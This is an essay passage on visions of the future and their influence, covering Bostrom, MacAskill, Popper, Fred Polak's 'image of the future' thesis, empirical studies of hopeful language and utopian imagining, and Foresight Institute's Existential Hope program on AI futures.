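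Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008) tries to convey a future beyond present understanding without describing it. A person from the future asks readers to recall the best moments of their lives and treat them as evidence of how good life could become. This avoids limiting the future to what people can already imagine, but an incomprehensible perfection gives them much less to want than believers have when they imagine heaven as a reunion with their family. It also gives them no guidance beyond keeping humanity alive and free long enough to find out what that future is like.

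### Whose future it is

Many people would refuse a mind the size of a planet. The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin complained that utopias had typically been European, masculine and always expanding, and a good number of AI utopias fit that description. MacAskill tries to avoid choosing for others by leaving the choice to future deliberation. His viatopia probably suits more people than a detailed utopia would, but it isn't neutral, and it best suits people who enjoy moral philosophy. A community that lives by revealed religion or inherited custom may not want to submit its way of life to a debate decided by the better argument. Material abundance also isn't something everyone wants regardless of their other goals, and many monks choose to live without it.

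The assumptions a vision of the future starts from matter as much as its values. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology's "prophets" for presenting superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. If the public accepts that, it can choose only among futures that include superintelligence. MacAskill isn't selling anything, but he too writes of the transition as already under way. Cave says that we must decide which transformations we want, but most people currently have no obvious place to take part in that decision.

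### A rich, safe world without a vote

Some writers think AI could make everyone wealthy and end war and most disease, but leave a few hundred people in control of the AI systems, with nobody else able to overrule or replace them. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), the futurist David Wood argues that AI could provide more than enough for everybody and still leave humanity in danger from the few people who control it. Hughes (2026), in *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, considers democratic control the central political question of the time.

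Whether this world counts as a utopia depends on whose blueprint is used. Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, might have approved of it if the few hundred were wise enough. Bellamy came close to describing it in *Looking Backward*, where citizens serve in an "industrial army" until the age of 45 and can't vote for the nation's president until they leave. But he states that rule openly, so readers can object to it. Bostrom assumes good government in his solved world so that he can discuss other questions, and he doesn't say who is in charge.

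Protopia has more trouble ruling out a future in which people gradually lose their influence over AI. Kelly has written, in a passage reproduced in a blog post titled *Protopia*, that a protopian future would include "unjust distributions" but that its net benefits would still attract people. Health and income could improve a little every year while the public's influence over AI shrinks by a smaller amount. Each year would bring a net benefit and so pass Kelly's test, but eventually most people would have no influence left. Kelly also says that people steer by watching for harms and inventing remedies, and that they should avoid reducing their options. People without a say can still notice a harm, but they need their rulers' permission to remedy it. To rule this future out, Kelly would have to treat the loss of control as worse than an ordinary loss, which he can't do just by adding up each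 year's gains and losses.

The rich, safe world is easiest to judge by MacAskill's list. It has all the material goods but lacks most of the conditions for steering, so it looks like a failed viatopia. His definition is more lenient than his list. If the few hundred rulers happen to be thoughtful, keep many futures open and listen to good arguments, their society could be on track for a near-best future even though nobody else has a vote. The requirement of stability would then count against removing them from power.

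Popper would have rejected this world whoever ruled it. He thought people should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much harm, rather than who should rule. He valued democracy because it lets citizens remove a government without bloodshed. A world where they can't do this is safe only as long as its rulers, and whoever succeeds them, remain kind.

### Detail and openness

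A detailed vision guides action because it rules things out. Bellamy's readers knew that he wanted the nation to own its industries, so they knew what to campaign for, and people who disliked the idea knew to stay away. Nearly everyone can agree to keep humanity's options open, but a legislator can't use that goal to decide whether to let companies publish the weights of their most powerful models. Publishing them keeps some options open by spreading control over AI to more people, but closes others because it can't be undone.

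A detailed vision of the future doesn't always appeal to fewer people than a vague one. Nikolay Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863) describes autonomous communes, and Engelsberg Ideas credits it with inspiring anarchists, socialists and democrats in tsarist Russia. Readers can take the parts they like, but they can also find later that they disagree about what they thought they had agreed on. Keeping the vision vague only delays that disagreement.

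A better compromise is to describe institutions in detail and let the inhabitants decide how to live. Popper's piecemeal reformers did have blueprints, but only for single institutions. A vision of 2035 could set out exactly who may shut down or redirect an AI system, how the public can replace those people, and who pays for the inspectors. People with very different ideas of a good life could support it, and critics could check whether it would work. It would not be exciting to read, but Kelly expected protopias to be less thrilling than utopias or dystopias, though still thrilling enough to aim for.

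## The claim that societies steer by images of the future

The choice between a detailed vision and an open one matters only if visions affect what societies do. In *The Image of the Future* (published in Dutch in 1955 and in English in 1961), Fred Polak argued that they do. He used the term *image of the future* for the picture a society shares of its own future, which excludes private daydreams and plans read only within a ministry.

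Polak (1907–1985) came from Amsterdam. SF Encyclopedia's *Polak, Fred* lists him as a sociologist, company director, government adviser and politician. He was Jewish and survived the German occupation by hiding for years. Elise Boulding, the American sociologist and peace activist who translated his book, wrote in *Futurology and the Imaging Capacity of the West* (1970) that when he began writing the book in The Hague in 1951, he felt he urgently had to tell his colleagues that the West was losing its ability to imagine a different future. The book won a Council of Europe award. *Midwives of the future*, a history of postwar futurism, counts Polak and Boulding among the intellectuals who made the future a utopian subject again.

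His evidence covers some thirty centuries, from ancient Iran, Israel and Greece to the social reformers of modern Europe. Two of his main examples are the Old Testament's promise that Israel would rise again and the kingdom of heaven that Jesus proclaimed. In Greek sculpture, and even in Greek columns, he saw an image of the fully developed human being. Utopias later replaced religious hopes as the main source of images. By the 1950s he thought both sources had dried up, since theologians had explained heaven away and novelists such as Huxley and Orwell wrote only warnings. *Pull of the Future*, a chapter of a master's thesis on imagined futures, quotes his conclusion that the rise and fall of images "precedes or accompanies" the rise and fall of cultures. He added that a culture doesn't last long once its image decays.

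### How an image is supposed to work

Polak starts from people's ability to live mentally in two worlds, the present one and an imagined one. Kelker (1996), in *A Feeling for the Future*, explains that an image of the future therefore has two functions. It lets people criticise their society by comparing it with a better one, and it influences their decisions by giving them something to aim at. Boulding writes in *Why Imagine The Future?* that imagery shapes intentions, which in turn shape the daily choices of families, businesses and nations.

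Polak thought that only a small elite produced new images of the future, and that legends, myths and art then carried them to everyone else. He thought the images' force was mainly emotional and aesthetic. As people act on an image, they change their society and its values, until the image no longer fits and somebody has to correct or replace it. A labour movement that wins the eight-hour day, for example, needs a new goal. Polak feared that the West had stopped producing new images. Tirade's *Een toekomstverkenner gestruikeld* (1957), a scathing review in a Dutch magazine, quotes his explanation that the old images had carried a time bomb. By partly coming true, they had worked against the images that would have replaced them, and in the end people gave up imagining a different world.

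He also sorted cultures by whether they saw existence as basically good, so that people could expect good things of the future, and whether they thought people could affect what happens. Boulding translated the first distinction as *essence* optimism or pessimism and the second as *influence* optimism or pessimism. A culture can combine them in any way. Kelker places the ancient Egyptians, who were preoccupied with death, among the essence pessimists. Augustine, who taught that God had already decided who would be saved, was an influence pessimist, while prophets who called on people to reform were influence optimists. Polak believed that a culture needed both kinds of optimism.

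The two questions separate attitudes to AI that an opinion poll may group together. Someone who expects AI to bring abundance whatever anyone does is an essence optimist and an influence pessimist, and has little reason to act. A safety researcher who expects catastrophe by default, but thinks enough work could prevent it, is an essence pessimist and an influence optimist. Kelker sees a similar combination in the early 1990s, when the futurist Richard Slaughter noticed that people talked mostly about futures they wanted to avoid. She takes their belief that they might avoid them as a sign of some influence optimism. On Polak's theory, then, a dark picture of AI is most damaging when it also convinces people that they are powerless.

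### Three different claims

People who repeat Polak's idea may mean any of three things. Polak himself claimed that images *cause* flourishing. Kelker quotes him as saying that a culture has exactly as much future as there is energy in its images. If he were right, almost any inspiring image would do some good, which would suit the existential hope program well. But showing this would require ruling out everything else that makes a culture thrive, including its harvests, neighbours and luck.

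A narrower claim is that reaching a particular future requires an image of it. Boulding came to this view through the peace movement. In an essay for the journal *Peace and Conflict Studies*, she recalls realising in the late 1970s that activists like her had no idea how a world without armies would function, and wondering how they could work for something they couldn't picture. She had published a paper on the problems of imagining such a world, *A Disarmed World* (1977). Remembering the book she had translated in the 1950s, she began to run workshops on imagining a world without weapons, which she developed with Warren Zeigler. Foresight makes the same claim in its slogan, "we cannot create what we cannot imagine."

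The least ambitious claim is that shared images help people coordinate. If many people expect the same future, each can prepare for it in a way that fits with what the others are doing. For example, according to an essay in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, American police dramas have led people around the world to demand a lawyer, a phone call and the right to silence when arrested, and police sometimes grant these even where no law requires it. The essay gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, because a suspect and an officer who have both seen such a show can behave as if the rule existed.

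A shared picture of the future can help companies cooperate when all they lack is confidence that the others will, but not when each would gain more by staying out while the others cooperate. Suppose that adopting a common safety standard costs an AI company $4 million, and is worth $10 million to it if its rivals adopt the standard too but nothing if they don't. Adopting is worthwhile if the company thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the others will. If every company puts the chance at 30%, none adopts. If a credible picture of an industry with the standard in place raises every company's estimate to 50%, they all adopt it. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. But if a company could make $12 million by staying out while its rivals adopted the standard, it would stay out even if it were certain they would adopt, because joining them would bring it only $6 million after costs.

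The existential hope program needs the coordination claim, that pictures of the future make it somewhat more likely that researchers, funders and officials will do things that fit together. This is close to how Foresight describes its own aim, and it doesn't require pictures to decide the fate of civilisations. The necessity claim wouldn't be enough even if it were true, because a picture can be necessary and still achieve nothing by itself.

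Kelker raises a doubt that applies even to this modest version. She points out that politicians make up positive images at will and usually fail to inspire anyone with them. She wonders whether what inspires people is the image or the myth behind it, meaning the story a society already tells about how the world works. If it is the myth, a commissioned scenario will bring people together only where it fits what they already believe.

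### Objections to Polak's history

Prosperity may produce hopeful images, rather than result from them. A society whose trade and armies are doing well has good reason to expect more of the same, and money to pay the artists who depict it. If the images reliably came first, that could help settle the question. But Polak says only that they precede *or accompany* the rise of a culture, and they would also accompany it if prosperity were the cause. In his favour, prosperity doesn't always bring hope, since Gallup finds more fear for the future in wealthy countries where people use AI every day. However, those countries are also doing well, at least economically, despite their rather dark pictures of what is coming.

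Polak's own decade is a better test. He wrote that the West had reached a dead point without precedent in world history, with no images of the future or mostly negative ones. Over the next twenty years, western Europe's economies grew faster than they ever had before or have since, and its governments expanded their welfare states and began to merge their markets. A defender could reply that hopeful images were there all along. Polak's Dutch reviewer lists several, including a united Europe and the United Nations, in *Vervolg Een toekomstverkenner gestruikeld*, the continuation of the review. That reply preserves the link between images and flourishing, but it means that Polak, after years of studying images, failed to recognise his own society's hopeful ones. A defender could also reply that Polak was concerned with spiritual vitality, not economic growth, but would then have to explain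 how to recognise spiritual vitality without looking at a society's images.

The reviewer's main complaint is that Polak forced history into a pattern he had chosen beforehand. China is the obvious missing case. By the reviewer's account, the Chinese created an exceptionally vigorous civilisation even though they looked stubbornly to the past for twenty-five centuries and their thinkers tended toward the scepticism that Polak considered a symptom of decay. Polak could have answered that his subject was the West, but that would make his theory of why cultures rise and fall much less interesting. The Western cases have problems too. The reviewer asks whether the ideal of the free personality also inspired the slaves of Athens, and notes that in Polak's account the Jewish image of the future faded into the background in Paul's theology just as Christianity began its triumphant spread. The structure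 of the Roman Empire may explain that spread better than any image does.

*Pull of the Future* quotes a milder version of this criticism from the futures researcher Dennis Morgan. He thinks the image of the future as a force pulling society forward is a modern phenomenon, tied to the idea of progress. If he is right, Polak attributed a modern way of thinking to earlier people who didn't have it. The thesis might still hold for the last three centuries, which are the most relevant to AI, but far fewer cases would support it.

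The thesis is also hard to falsify. Polak says Greece declined while its images of the future were flourishing, and that their flourishing caused the decline because the Greek spirit had outgrown the city-state. He therefore blames some collapses on fading images and another on flourishing ones. He also announces an age without images, then says that no age is ever without them, because even a missing image is a kind of image. A testable version would specify in advance which images count, how to measure their strength, and how soon an effect should appear. Later researchers have tried statistical tests roughly along these lines. Ruud van der Helm, another futures researcher, calls the book a manifesto for an active cultural politics, which seems fair.

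Shared images have also guided disastrous projects. The reviewer points out that Mussolini had his new Roman Empire and Hitler his Third Reich, both in the century that Polak accused of having no images. Polak had himself hidden from the Nazis, and his explanation, in Kelker's summary, is that an ideal goes wrong when people narrow it to a particular nation or goal. It then hardens into ideology and destroys itself. Explorers' hunger for knowledge turned into colonial rule this way, and philosophical hopes for perpetual peace, mixed with ideas of racial supremacy, ended in the world wars.

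This at least gives people a warning sign before the disaster. But it doesn't fit Soviet communism well, because the Soviet founders promised liberation to the workers of every country. Popper's explanation fits that case better, since his concern was whether anyone could stop the people carrying out the plan. If images are as powerful as Polak believed, producing them is risky, even when they are hopeful and inclusive.

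### Futures that nobody pictured

The necessity claim is easier to test than Polak's account of civilisations. The cure for plague and the unplanned benefits of the industrial revolution both count against the necessity claim as a general rule.

The Italian poet Petrarch lived through the Black Death in the fourteenth century. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), an interview in Asterisk magazine, Beatrice Erkers recalls an earlier remark by the historian and novelist Ada Palmer that Petrarch could imagine political change but not the end of disease. Palmer replies that Petrarch thought war would be easier to defeat than plague, but that people have made more progress against plague.

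Petrarch himself contributed to this without meaning to. He wanted to produce wise rulers by educating them as the ancient Romans had been, so he inspired people to collect ancient books in libraries. According to a summary of Palmer's account on the Dwarkesh Podcast page for her interview, the printing press made the books widely available, and two hundred years later medical students were reading the Roman poet Lucretius, who believed that everything consists of atoms. They wondered whether diseases might work that way too, and this line of thought eventually led to germ theory, vaccines and a cure for the plague. Lucretius deserves only part of the credit, since the final steps took another three centuries and better microscopes. But the people who filled the libraries weren't trying to end disease. The wise rulers Petrarch wanted never appeared, and the world that developed instead doesn't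 share his values.

Petrarch did have an image of the future, although he had copied it from the past, and it attracted money and talent for generations. The example supports Polak's view that images attract effort, but it undermines the idea that they steer societies, because the effort led somewhere that nobody had aimed for. The Dutch reviewer thought this was the usual pattern, and wrote that people have more often made the future without any view of it than with one, by experimenting with matter and energy and getting results they didn't foresee. Some large changes happen without any shared aim. Birth rates fell across much of Europe in the late nineteenth century because millions of couples separately decided to have fewer children, without needing an image of a society of small families.

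Other outcomes do seem to require people to picture them first. Edward Jenner, who developed the smallpox vaccine, wrote in 1801 that vaccination must end in the disease's annihilation. But vaccination alone was not enough, and a century and a half later smallpox was still killing people in poor countries, though most rich ones were free of it. The members of the World Health Organization adopted global eradication as a goal in 1959 and stepped up the campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Eradication had to be a deliberate effort, because health workers needed to keep searching for cases when hardly any were left, which made sense only if other countries were doing the same.

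So the claim that images of the future are necessary is false in general but plausible for goals that many parties must deliberately achieve together. In the case of AI, a new medicine may come out of research started for another reason, as germ theory did. An international system for inspecting AI data centres would require deliberate cooperation, as did eradicating smallpox and as would Boulding's disarmed world. Images of the future are therefore much more likely to be indispensable for institutions of this kind than for the technologies that such images usually focus on.

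Palmer is hopeful about imagination. According to Foresight Institute's *Hope Drop #34*, she argues that Renaissance thinkers had only their own history to draw on, while people today can choose from an endless supply of invented worlds. Having more of these worlds makes it more likely that one resembles the actual future, but people still can't know which one. When Erkers asked her about the modern version of Petrarch's blind spot, Palmer talked about support for science and engineering at the expense of the humanities and social sciences. More science fiction wouldn't correct that funding bias by itself.

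### Imaginaries and fictional expectations

Later scholars have described more carefully how images of the future affect what people do. In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, and her colleague Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term *sociotechnical imaginary*. Jasanoff later defined it as a vision of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that people hold collectively and act out in public, and that institutions keep stable. The role of institutions is the main addition to Polak's account. A vision becomes an imaginary when agencies, laws and budgets come to depend on it, so a scenario on a nonprofit's website is at most a candidate to become one.

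Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the atom as a dangerous force that a responsible state could contain, so Americans argued about safety, licensing and waste. South Korean governments presented it as a means of national development, and public debate was largely about what would make the country strong. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities cancelled many planned reactors, while South Korea kept building. Imaginaries can't fully explain this difference, because American utilities also faced high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand. But the comparison shows how two countries can ask different questions about much the same technology.

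The German sociologist Jens Beckert works on a smaller scale. In *Imagined Futures* (2016), he asks how people can invest when the future is too uncertain for them to calculate the odds. He argues that investors choose a story about the future and act as if it were true. He calls these stories *fictional expectations* because, like novels, they describe a world that doesn't exist. Unlike readers of novels, investors put money on the story and may drop it when the evidence contradicts it. Their decisions depend on whether the story is credible and whether other people believe it, so anyone with something to sell has a reason to shape expectations. Beckert's account also helps to explain the appeal of what Foresight's program calls hyper-entities, imagined future things that attract effort before anyone has built them.

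The internet boom of the late 1990s is a good example. Telecommunications companies and American officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would multiply it by nearly 2,000 in three years. The claim had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996. But Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs estimated in 1998 that traffic was only doubling about once a year, or growing about eightfold in three years.

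A company that believed the faster rate had to lay fibre-optic cable immediately or lose the market to a rival that did, and it had even more reason to hurry if its rivals believed the figure too. Investors and lenders put in hundreds of billions of dollars. By 2002 most of the new cable lay unused, and WorldCom, whose internet subsidiary had helped to spread the figure, had gone bankrupt. The expectation had coordinated people very well around a wrong number. Other companies later bought the cable cheaply and used it to carry the traffic that eventually came, so part of the imagined future did arrive. Coffman and Odlyzko had published their estimate more than a year before share prices collapsed, but most investors kept believing the more exciting figure.

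## Measured effects of hopeful images on societies and individuals

Polak selected his own historical cases, so critics could always cite counterexamples. Psychologists and economists have since scored school readers, old books, newspapers and speeches for signs of ambition or hope, and compared the scores with economic performance. Their studies bear on premise 1, that the futures societies imagine guide them. Premise 4, that commissioned images change what people do, needs evidence about individuals. Social psychologists have gathered a little, but neither their research nor the work on societies concerns AI.

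### Achievement in children's stories

The best-known attempt is *The Achieving Society* (1961), in which the American psychologist David McClelland asked whether the motives in a country's children's stories predict its economic growth. His team collected school readers from 23 countries for around 1925 and from 40 for around 1950, and picked 21 stories per country at random. They had the stories translated and changed the characters' names so that scorers couldn't tell which country a story came from.

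The scorers looked for *need for achievement*, which McClelland defined as the desire to do something better, faster or with less effort. They applied the definition literally. In a related study of folk tales, a story about a spider outwitting an elephant in a butting contest didn't count because the teller never said the spider wanted to win.

McClelland measured growth mainly by how much electricity output per person rose between 1929 and 1950, compared with the rise he would expect from a country's starting level. Across 22 countries, the 1925 scores correlated with this measure at 0.53, so they account for about 28% of the differences in growth. The 1950 scores had almost no correlation with the growth that came before them (0.03). McClelland concluded that the motive comes before the growth.

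McClelland's result depends a lot on the choices he made. With national income in place of electricity, the correlation is only 0.25, too low to be significant with so few countries. The Second World War is another problem, because countries with low scores in 1925, such as the Netherlands and Belgium, often suffered the most damage. Adjusting for that damage lowers the main correlation from 0.53 to 0.37. McClelland preferred not to adjust, arguing that a Germany more interested in business might have stayed out of the war. But that argument gives little reason to ignore the damage to Belgium, which Germany invaded.

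In a new introduction in 1976, McClelland agreed with critics that failing to control for other causes was one of the book's biggest weaknesses. By then Kenneth Southwood had compared the 1950 scores with 22 other variables. Need for achievement still predicted growth, but Southwood also found that countries with less political competition grew faster in the 1950s, a strong correlation that McClelland hadn't looked for. Between 1929 and 1950 the more democratic countries had done better, a reversal that can happen when a sample has only a few dozen countries.

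Economists had disputed McClelland's figures since the 1960s. Beugelsdijk and Smeets (2008), in *Entrepreneurial Culture and Economic Growth*, re-estimated the relationship using a type of growth model economists generally accept and found no support for it.

Even a solid correlation would have given the existential hope program little support, because the stories are about striving and few would count as pictures of a future society. McClelland also treated them as a sign of what adults already valued. A child who read one at the age of nine in 1925 was 34 in 1950, so older people who had never seen these readers did much of the work behind the growth. He later tried to raise the motive through training courses for business people, and reported that it could be done. But when his consulting firm took motivation psychology to the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1969, promising economic growth,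 the project failed within three years, according to the history *Social intervention in Curaçao*.

### Belief in progress before the industrial revolution

The economic historian Joel Mokyr has a theory much like Polak's, but about Britain's industrialisation. He argues that Enlightenment thinkers such as Francis Bacon spread the belief that knowledge of nature could improve human life, and that Britain industrialised because it also had the craftsmen to act on this belief. Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics and used his lecture to ask whether progress can continue. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) discusses the lecture.

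*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. According to a 2024 draft of the paper, software used each book's vocabulary to place it between science, religion and political economy. The book's progress score was the share of its words that came from a list of seven, including *improvement*, *advance* and *betterment*. Its industry score was based on terms, such as *crane*, from the indexes of Victorian machinery handbooks.

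Books that mixed the language of science with that of political economy became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. From the eighteenth century, books with a lot of industrial vocabulary did too, especially if they also mixed the two. In the draft, purely scientific books stayed roughly neutral. Martin Clare's *The Motion of Fluids* (1735) is typical of the books that scored high for both industry and progress. It explains siphons, pumps and engines in terms that "the Unlearned" could follow, in the hope of benefiting mankind.

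The main weakness of this evidence is that it doesn't show whether the belief in progress or industrialisation came first. The draft's abstract dated the progress-oriented industrial books from the seventeenth century, while the published one dates them from the eighteenth. Britain began to industrialise in the middle of the eighteenth century, so the later date shortens any lead the belief had. Working machines may have inspired the language of progress. George Stephenson's 1831 report on a proposed Irish railway scores very high for industry and promises Ireland prosperity, but he was already a famous railway engineer when he wrote it. Almelhem and colleagues warn in the draft that their regressions don't show causes. Counting words is also crude, since *rise* may refer to the price of corn and *advance* to a loan, and both uses are common in political economy.

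In the draft, the researchers also used a second list, with words such as *hopeful*, *sanguine* and *utopian*, to check that they weren't just measuring cheerfulness. Books that mixed science and political economy used these words less than almost any other books. The list is imperfect because it includes *trust* and *assurance*, which religious writers use constantly. Still, if a belief helped Britain to industrialise, it was probably the belief that people could improve particular things, such as pumps and roads. That belief is closer to Kelly's protopia than to a picture of a finished society.

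### Positive language and economic decline

Sevincer, Wagner and colleagues (2014) report a result less welcome to the program in *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses*. One of them, Gabriele Oettingen, had found that people who fantasise about success tend to put in less effort, and they wanted to know whether the same is true of a whole country.

The first study used 99 articles about the financial crisis from the business pages of *USA Today*, one for each week from August 2007 to June 2009. A program scored each article by subtracting negative-emotion words from positive ones and past-tense words from future-tense ones, then adding the two results. The higher an article scored, the more the Dow Jones share index tended to fall the following week. The effect was modest, accounting for about 7% of the variation, and was weaker after a month.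 Falls in the index didn't predict more positive articles afterwards.

They then scored 21 presidential inaugural addresses, from 1933 to 2009. More positive addresses were followed by weaker growth and worse unemployment over the next four years. This relationship was much stronger, accounting for about 30% of the variation, and it held without Franklin Roosevelt's unusual first address.

The scores reflect tone more than images of the future. For example, a sentence reporting that the head of General Motors believed things would get better soon counts as positive thinking. An article could also score above average just by using the future tense often. The program's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings of the speeches (correlation 0.79) but only moderately with those of the articles (0.49).

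Economic cycles could also explain the result for presidents. A president who takes office near the top of a boom has good reason to sound optimistic, and a slowdown is then likely regardless of the speech. Sevincer and colleagues found that economic change over the previous four years didn't predict how positive an address was. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an economy can improve for four years and still be depressed, as America's was in 1937. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

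About a dozen presidents gave those 21 addresses, and in a sample that small, the findings depend a lot on which outcome a researcher picks. *Catalytic Leadership*, a conference poster, reports that inclusive, honest and future-focused presidential language was associated with higher wages for unskilled workers and better ratings from historians, but not with patents or the prison population.

### What people intend after imagining a better society

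Studies of individuals avoid some of these problems, because researchers can ask people directly what they picture. In *Collective futures* (2013), Bain, Hornsey and colleagues looked for the features of an imagined society that go with support for creating it. In eight studies with 595 people in total, participants imagined 2050 after a particular change, such as success against climate change, the legalisation of marijuana, or more power for some religious group. They rated how that society would differ from today's in problems such as crime and inequality, in education and technology, and in people's character and values. The researchers compared these ratings with what participants were willing to support now.

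Support was consistently linked only to expecting people in 2050 to be warmer and more moral, not to expecting better technology or less crime. If this holds for AI, a vision of cures and cheap energy may move people less than one that shows how they would treat each other. But the studies are correlational, and the causation could easily run the other way. Someone who already wants marijuana to be legal may expect legalisation to make people kinder.

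In the first experiment in *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018), 201 Americans recruited online either wrote about their own ideal society before answering a questionnaire or went straight to the questionnaire. Those who wrote about a utopia were more willing to work for social change, for example by volunteering or giving money, averaging 4.76 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.34 for the others. They were also less satisfied with their present society (2.61 compared with 3.18), but no keener to escape into daydreams.

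Writing about anything might have had this effect, so the second experiment, with 197 people, asked comparison groups to write about an ordinary day or their society as it is. Imagining a utopia again increased willingness to act, and the effect was about the same whether or not participants then described the present. Participants who described the present before the utopia were no more willing to act than the comparison groups. Fernando and colleagues connect this with mental contrasting, in which people picture a wished-for future and then the obstacles in its way. They suspect that anyone who imagines a utopia compares it with the present without being asked.

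These experiments are the best evidence for premise 4, but they differ greatly from what the program does. Participants reported their intentions within minutes, when stating an intention took no effort. They also invented their own utopias, whereas readers of a Foresight scenario are given someone else's. The effect is probably also smaller than the published summary suggests. The average of 0.66 standard deviations combines the experiments with surveys, which showed only that people who thought more highly of utopian thinking were also more willing to act. In the first experiment alone, the effect was 0.34.

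The experiments also had no group that imagined a terrible society. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, a later article that draws on them, proposes that a dystopia can also guide people by giving them something to avoid. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that imagining a utopia makes people more ready to act than not imagining one, but no evidence that it works better than imagining a dystopia.

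### Why the results can disagree

Each research team measured something different, so their findings on hope conflict less than they first appear to. On a quick reading, the research shows that hope strengthens economies, damages them, and makes people better citizens.

| Study | What stood for the hopeful image | Outcome | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClelland | Striving in children's stories | Electricity output and income | About 20 years |
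| Almelhem and colleagues | Words for progress in books | Britain's industrialisation | Decades, order uncertain |
| Sevincer and colleagues | Positive and future-tense words | Share prices, output and jobs | One week to four years |
| Bain and colleagues | Expected features of society in 2050 | Present attitudes and intentions | None |
| Fernando and colleagues | A utopia of the participant's own | Stated willingness to act | Minutes |

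A sentence such as "this pump is an advance on the old one" would raise a book's progress score but probably not its score on the newspaper measure. "Everything will be wonderful" would do the reverse. It's quite possible that the first kind of sentence is associated with growth and the second with trouble.

The measured effect also depends on when it is measured. Someone who measured the effect of the internet boom in 2002, when most of the new cable lay unused, would have found a disaster, but by 2012 they might have found a benefit.

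A pattern among countries also needn't match the pattern among the people in them. For example, hopeful people everywhere might work harder than their gloomy neighbours, while leaders give their most hopeful speeches when a crisis is coming. Hopeful speeches would then precede bad years even though hope helped every person who had it. This national correlation would be consistent with an experiment showing that hope helps individuals, but the experiment wouldn't explain it.

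A wish may have different effects from a plan. Sevincer and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Shelley Taylor and others in which students who pictured getting an A ended up with lower grades than students who pictured the steps that lead to one. This would fit the contrast between Clare's explanations of pumps and a newspaper's vague promise of recovery. But Fernando's participants reported being more ready to act even though nobody asked them how to reach their utopias. Perhaps a wish is enough to strengthen people's intentions, but they need a plan to act on them, though none of these researchers tested that directly.

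### What a test of AI visions would need

A good test of premise 4 would randomly assign people to read one of four texts: a hopeful AI scenario with a route to it, the same scenario without the route, an equally vivid warning, or a neutral account of AI. The participants should resemble the people Foresight hopes to influence, such as researchers, officials and students choosing a career, because people who take online surveys seldom make decisions about AI.

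The study would have to measure what people do months later, such as applying for a job, donating, or commenting on a proposed law. The researchers would need to record which work people moved toward, because a vision could motivate talented students either to build AI faster or to go into safety research. They should also ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is, which would give some evidence on premise 5 as well.

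Such a test would have to be large. If the effect were as big as in Fernando's first experiment, about 136 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. But effects on real behaviour after several months are usually much smaller than effects on intentions. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 people per group, or more than 6,000 altogether.

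No published study appears to have done this for AI visions. Premise 1 is even harder to test, because nobody can assign whole societies to different futures. The closest substitute would be to randomly choose which universities or cities get a program first and compare them with those still waiting.

A nonprofit could start with a cheaper study. When a course or workshop on positive futures has more applicants than places, the organisers could fill some places by lottery and find out a year later what the lottery's winners and losers are doing. They would also need a third group that took a similar course without the visions, since any course gives people new contacts and a reason to keep going.

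## What Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program does

Foresight Institute already runs a course, a fellowship and several competitions that such a study could use. It was promoting unbuilt technologies long before anyone there used the phrase "existential hope". According to its *About* page, Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded it in 1986. That year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines that would build things atom by atom. Nobody knew how to make such machines, but he expected them to make goods cheap and repair the body, and warned that machines able to copy themselves might get out of control. Foresight tried to interest scientists in nanotechnology, and since 1993 it has given Feynman Prizes for advances in the field.

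Allison Duettmann, now Foresight's chief executive, studied philosophy and public policy with a focus on AI safety. Her 2018 website was a set of shared documents that anyone could comment on. According to Moore, its reading lists included Nietzsche and Sartre on meaninglessness. The site was then dormant for a long time until a team reorganised it as a guide to projects that readers could join. Beatrice Erkers, who had worked in publishing, directs the program, and Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers* lists her as its co-founder. She was also Foresight's chief operating officer in 2023 and 2024, but someone else now has that job. One other employee, a communications specialist, has "Existential Hope" in their job title.

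The two grants on public record that mention the program come from Future of Life Institute. Its grant notice *Foresight Institute* (2023) recommends $1 million for Foresight and names Existential Hope as the only project, but doesn't reserve the money for it. Its *Foresight Institute* (2026) recommends another $485,000 specifically to expand the program and involve more people from around the world. Foresight has announced about $50,000 in prizes since 2024, so most of the program's money presumably pays for staff, events and production.

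### The 2023 workshop and the 2024 hackathon

Duettmann and Erkers held Existential Hope Day in San Francisco on 27 February 2023 to clarify what a positive future might look like and why people had neglected the idea. Besides "Flying Cows" and "Good Singularity", the participants produced four other scenarios. In "Epistemic Revolution", AI helps people learn much faster and settle conflicts. In "AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing", software analyzes people's past choices and points out habits that work against their goals. "Multigenerational Habitat in Space" includes zero-gravity sports and spaceships with fish ponds. In "Paretotopia", AI mediates between communities with different ideas of a meaningful life. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, whose test for an improvement is that nobody ends up worse off.

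The participants had only one day, which left their work underdeveloped. For example, "Epistemic Revolution" mentions the danger that a few people might end up controlling the AI, but says only that society will need to prevent this. The organisers asked the audience how optimistic they were but published no figures, so readers can't tell whether the day changed anyone's outlook.

A year later the program moved from imagining worlds to designing institutions, the work most likely to require a shared picture of the future. *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon* (Erkers, 2024) describes how 61 people, including mentors and judges, spent two days designing organisations to guide transformative AI. They first listed 36 goals and sorted the main ones into six categories, and each participant then had three votes for the most pressing.

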